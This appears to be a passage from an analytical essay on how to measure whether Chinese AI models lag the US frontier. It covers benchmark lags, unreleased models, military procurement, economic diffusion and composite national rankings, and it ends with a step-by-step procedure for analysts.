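On CAISI's published scale, each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by about ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so on a task that GPT-5.5 solves nine times in ten, V4 Pro would succeed about four times in ten. The choice of fields also affects the result, because CAISI gives each field equal weight. CAISI included abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek's weakest areas, when it assessed V4 Pro but not when it assessed GLM-5.2.

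Analysts also need a rule for comparing models whose scores don't match exactly. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the newsletter writer scaling01, describes three. Suppose the leading country releases a model that scores 48 in January and one that scores 55 in May, and the follower reaches 50 in August. The follower is three months behind the next model above it and seven months behind the next one below. Drawing a straight line between the leader's two scores gives a lag of about six months. Raschka uses the next model above, which gives the shortest lag.

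Gaps measured in percent are harder to interpret than gaps measured in months. In October 2026 China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. That month Kimi K3.1 Pro was 5% below the leader on the Artificial Analysis index. By late November it was 28% below, scoring 47 against the leader's 65. Anthropic had released a stronger model, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests, which lowered the score of an unchanged Kimi model by 8 points.

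These problems make it hard to tell whether the gap is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI's May data showed a widening gap, while Artificial Analysis's showed a fairly steady one. In Raschka's figures, the lag at release shrank from 130 days for R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The safest conclusion is that China's best public models are usually three to eight months behind, with shorter lags just after a strong release and longer ones on private tests.

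Results vary even within cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of attack in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest American models achieved it in 20 on average. But in November an Israeli security company found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash confirmed 93% of the weaknesses planted in its test applications, more than any Google, xAI or OpenAI model it tested. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* cautions that this does not make the Chinese models better in general. The company gave the models leads to follow and did not test Anthropic's models.

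### What unreleased models hide

All these estimates compare models that outsiders could test. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The lag between the labs' best internal models is the public lag, plus the time the leader waits before releasing a model, minus the time the follower waits. If a leading American lab waits five months and a Chinese lab waits one, a public lag of three months means an internal lag of seven.

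The delay between training a model and releasing it can be long. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months before releasing it. Comparisons of public models can therefore miss more capable ones. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations before offering anything similar to the public. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored 21% on the test of browser attacks, the best publicly available model scored 41%, and Mythos Preview scored 57%. Including Mythos Preview widens the gap between GLM-5.2 and the top model from 20 to 36 percentage points.

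The mix of firms affects how much of a country's AI capability is publicly visible. A startup that needs users and investors has a strong reason to release its best model quickly. A rich incumbent can keep a model for its own researchers, and a state lab can keep one secret for military reasons. Public rankings may therefore understate a country's capability more if its leading developers are rich incumbents or state labs than if they are startups.

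An assessment can also draw on developers' own opinions. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen team, estimated a 20% or lower chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Lin said American labs could use large amounts of computing power for research, while Chinese labs used most of theirs to serve customers. Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, warned that the gap might be growing despite the success of China's open-weight models.

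People who want more chips have a reason to stress how far behind they are. But Zhipu had listed its shares in Hong Kong two days earlier, which gave Tang a reason to sound confident. The strong Chinese models released since then do not prove Lin wrong either, because a follower can shorten its lag without overtaking the leader.

### Can the government use the models?

A government can order a state-owned developer to work for the military, but it may have to persuade a private one. This suggests that a country with mostly private AI developers has less military capability than its best model implies. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon supports this, although the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI. Evidence from China gives less reason to discount private companies' models when assessing military capability.

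Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes were the biggest individual winners. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, about three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and many of these were young. The notices cover all kinds of AI, and most of the companies were not building frontier models.

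The military also wants to use DeepSeek's models. In October 2025 Reuters reported finding a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. An unnamed American official had told Reuters in June that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the military and related organisations, a figure Reuters could not verify. A tender that mentions DeepSeek does not show that DeepSeek sold anything, because another company may have installed the model, and the military could have downloaded it without asking anyone.

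When a firm releases open weights, its ownership matters less to who can use its models. The developer cannot switch off a downloaded model or enforce a ban on military use. The model's built-in refusals are not much of an obstacle either, since CAISI notes that users who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards. An analyst who counted only state-owned firms would therefore greatly underestimate what the Chinese military can use. But anyone else can download the same model, so it gives the military little advantage over its rivals.

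Besides a model, the armed forces need secure computers, suitable data and people who know when to trust its answers. Procurement records are better evidence of what officials want than of what works, and they omit secret contracts.

### Spread through the economy

Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, told a US Senate committee that assessments of national power should distinguish a country's ability to invent technology from its ability to spread it. Ding argued that China was far from being a science and technology superpower when judged by its ability to spread technology. This was a broad claim about the economy, so a stronger Chinese model does not by itself refute it.

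An incumbent with many customers, such as a telecoms company or a state-owned bank, may do more to spread AI than a better lab with few customers. Startups can help by offering cheap models that other companies adapt. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, but up to 41% more on the other two.

Use of a country's models is also different from use of AI within that country. Mozilla found that Chinese models made up seven of the ten that developers used most in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hundreds of models. Many of their users may have been outside China, in which case the productivity gains went to other countries too. Shares of use can also differ from shares of revenue. Between May and September 2025, developers of proprietary models earned 96% of the money that OpenRouter's users spent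 on models.

The best open-weight model may also be impractical for most companies. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 AI chips. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. A company that wants to keep its data on its own computers may therefore be further behind than the headline lag suggests.

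### What national rankings count

Composite rankings, which combine many measures of AI into one score, can reward governments for announcing plans. The Global AI Index, published by the British company Tortoise Media, includes government strategy as one of its seven categories and counts spending commitments towards it. In 2023 Saudi Arabia came first in that category and 31st overall. Strategy had a small enough weight to limit the distortion, but a ranking with fewer categories can be badly distorted.

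Suppose a ranking gives equal weight to models, research, private investment and announced state spending, each scored from 0 to 100. Country C scores 60, 60, 60 and 10, for an average of 47.5. Country D scores 40, 50, 40 and 90, for an average of 55. D ranks higher even though C scores higher on models, research and private investment. If the ranking counted only money actually spent, and D had spent a tenth of what it announced, D's spending score would fall to 9 and its average to about 35.

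Money that a government has actually spent is still a cost of building AI capability, not a measure of it. If two countries build equally good models and one uses half as much public money, a ranking that adds spending to performance will put the more efficient country second. Such a ranking can also count the same support twice, when a state fund's purchase of shares in a startup appears as both public spending and startup investment. Spending is better used in a separate forecast of future models, where an analyst can later check whether it helped.

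Qian also argues, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, that commentators in American debates about China mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and individual examples for the whole industry. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses nearly two-thirds of it, and more power cannot replace missing chips. Stories about star researchers returning to China are also misleading, since of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

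Qian wants to show that the United States can safely regulate the pace of AI, much as Toner, Xiao and Ding wanted to show that it could safely regulate the industry. A political aim does not make Qian's evidence wrong, but the earlier essay is a reason to treat it carefully. That essay rightly dismissed the hype around Wu Dao 2.0, but then made the third of Qian's mistakes in the other direction by treating a few disappointing models as evidence about the whole country.

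### A procedure for analysts

An analyst could avoid most of these errors with a short procedure:

1. Decide which of the five meanings of capability the question is about, and give a date for every figure.
2. List the developers by type and by their relationship with the government when they built their models. Include companies with no official title.
3. Compare their models on at least one public index and one set of private tests. Report a range, and say whether it measures the lag at release or now.
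4. Remove the best developer and repeat the comparison. Then consider what would happen if all the developers lost something they share, such as rented foreign chips.
5. Look for evidence that the government and businesses actually use the models, such as contracts, installed systems and paying customers.
6. Keep announced money, spent money and results in separate columns.
7. Search for likely newcomers, and repeat the search every few months.

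Analysts looking for newcomers should start with what a lab needs rather than with ministries' lists. Useful signs include large chip purchases, the hiring of experienced researchers, technical papers with original designs, and sudden price cuts that competitors feel they have to match. A newcomer's owner may be in another industry, as High-Flyer was.

DeepSeek showed most of these signs before it became famous, from its owner's early chip purchases to the price war it started eight months before R1. A search for the same signs would also have found 01.AI and Baichuan, which later stopped competing to build frontier models. An analyst should therefore expect most firms on such a list to fail, and judge the list by whether it includes the next leader.
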